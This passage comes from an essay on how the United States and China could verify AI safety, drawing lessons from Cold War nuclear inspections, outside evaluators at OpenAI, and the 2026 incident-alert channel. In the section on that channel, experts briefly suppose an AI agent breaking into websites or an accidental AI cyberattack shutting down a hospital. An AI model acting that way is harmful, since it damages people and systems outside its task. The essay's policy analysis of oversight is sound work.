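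Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about protecting secrets. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors work close to sensitive equipment. He argues that if researchers can develop secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing the data on them, the remaining worries would be no worse than those governments accepted for nuclear weapons. His argument mainly concerns rules that inspectors could check by examining chips. Assessing whether a company is developing a model safely requires more information, so the company's secrets are harder to protect.

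Another reply is to send a neutral evaluator and let both governments read its report. METR, for example, could see OpenAI's training records without passing them to Beijing. But Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit that had negotiated its access with an American company. An international agency might be easier to trust, though a rival could try to recruit one of its staff as a spy.

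Sharing information is contentious even between OpenAI and friendly evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, even an evaluator with excellent computer access would learn less if staff were afraid to talk.

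With reciprocal visits, both sides would risk having secrets stolen. This might discourage theft, since a country whose inspectors stole something could lose its own access. But if one side had more to learn, the other would have more to lose. Reciprocal visits would be easier for two developers at about the same level, or for models that both had already replaced. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger objection to letting Chinese specialists watch a leading American company train its newest model than to letting them test an older one in a sealed room.

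### Whether the two governments would agree

President Trump has backed voluntary outside evaluation, and in late September the largest American developers signed a White House accord calling for it. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An American company could probably let in a British testing body without trouble. The American government would be much less likely to accept inspectors from China, and could forbid their visits on security grounds even if the company wanted them.

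Some members of Congress want far stricter rules, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called for a pause in advanced AI development. Such domestic regulation might force companies to give American officials access, but it would not provide a foreign government with anything to trade.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May. On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls separate, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

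Both governments announced the results of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement used "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

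The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold and technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

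Bessent hoped for a little more from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He said in a November 10 speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would give each government something useful and let specialists meet, without requiring either government to let the other test a model.

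On November 16, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China objected. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators had predicted before the September summit that Washington would tighten its controls whatever the outcome of the talks.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called at Shenzhen for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, and even if it is a firm commitment, neither side has a way to check it.

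The dialogue therefore offers less access than the 1992 umbrella agreement, which at least gave Americans a right to examine what they had supplied. Neither September statement provides for visits to AI companies, tests of each other's models or inspection of records. The channel could still lead to closer work. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, specialists from the two countries might have to compare logs to solve the problem. The scientists who later opened the closed nuclear cities first met at conferences and during a joint test of how to measure nuclear explosions. But they went on to exchange physics that both governments considered safe to share, and it is unclear how much AI safety knowledge either government would consider safe to share.

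### How long a developer would need help

A fence at a Russian depot needed repairs for years, but its owner eventually had the skills and money to make them. AI developers release new models often, and each may behave differently, so an evaluation soon goes out of date. A company that wants believable evidence of safety will therefore keep needing someone to produce it.

However, a company could stop wanting the evidence. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months, and OpenAI describes its agreements with the four groups as a first phase. The incidents of 2026 put both companies under pressure to show that outsiders were watching. If that pressure eases, or evaluators publish something embarrassing, a company can easily end a voluntary arrangement. Developers can also hire the people who know how to run the tests, or buy the firms that employ them.

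Reciprocal access might last longer. If American experts could visit Chinese developers only while Chinese experts could visit American ones, the United States would lose its own access by ending Chinese visits, however rich its companies were. The arrangement would then depend on relations between the two governments. In the Russian case, poor relations between Washington and Moscow abruptly ended the remaining work on nuclear material in 2014.

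### Proposals that start from treaties

Some researchers have looked to Cold War agreements for ways to oversee AI, but they have mostly studied treaties. Wasil and colleagues compare five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the biological weapons treaty, and a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Baker studies nuclear nonproliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits, and test bans. Neither study includes Cooperative Threat Reduction among its cases.

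Wasil and colleagues consider offering countries benefits for joining an AI agreement. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly share safe and useful applications with countries that accept its rules. This would matter most to countries with little AI of their own, while the United States and China, where the leading developers are, would need it least.

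Baker proposes starting with a limited inspection system and giving it enough authority to expand when governments become more willing. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and he finds no known major failure in their record. The weaker systems failed most notably when IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones. Inspectors who saw only the training runs a developer chose to show them could miss secret runs in the same way.

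His plan would fit the US-China dialogue, which could begin with incident reports and add joint tests of older models. But the nuclear systems Baker describes grew stronger because governments negotiated new rights, some of them after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. In Russia, by contrast, access to the weapons complex narrowed while the American budget was still rising.
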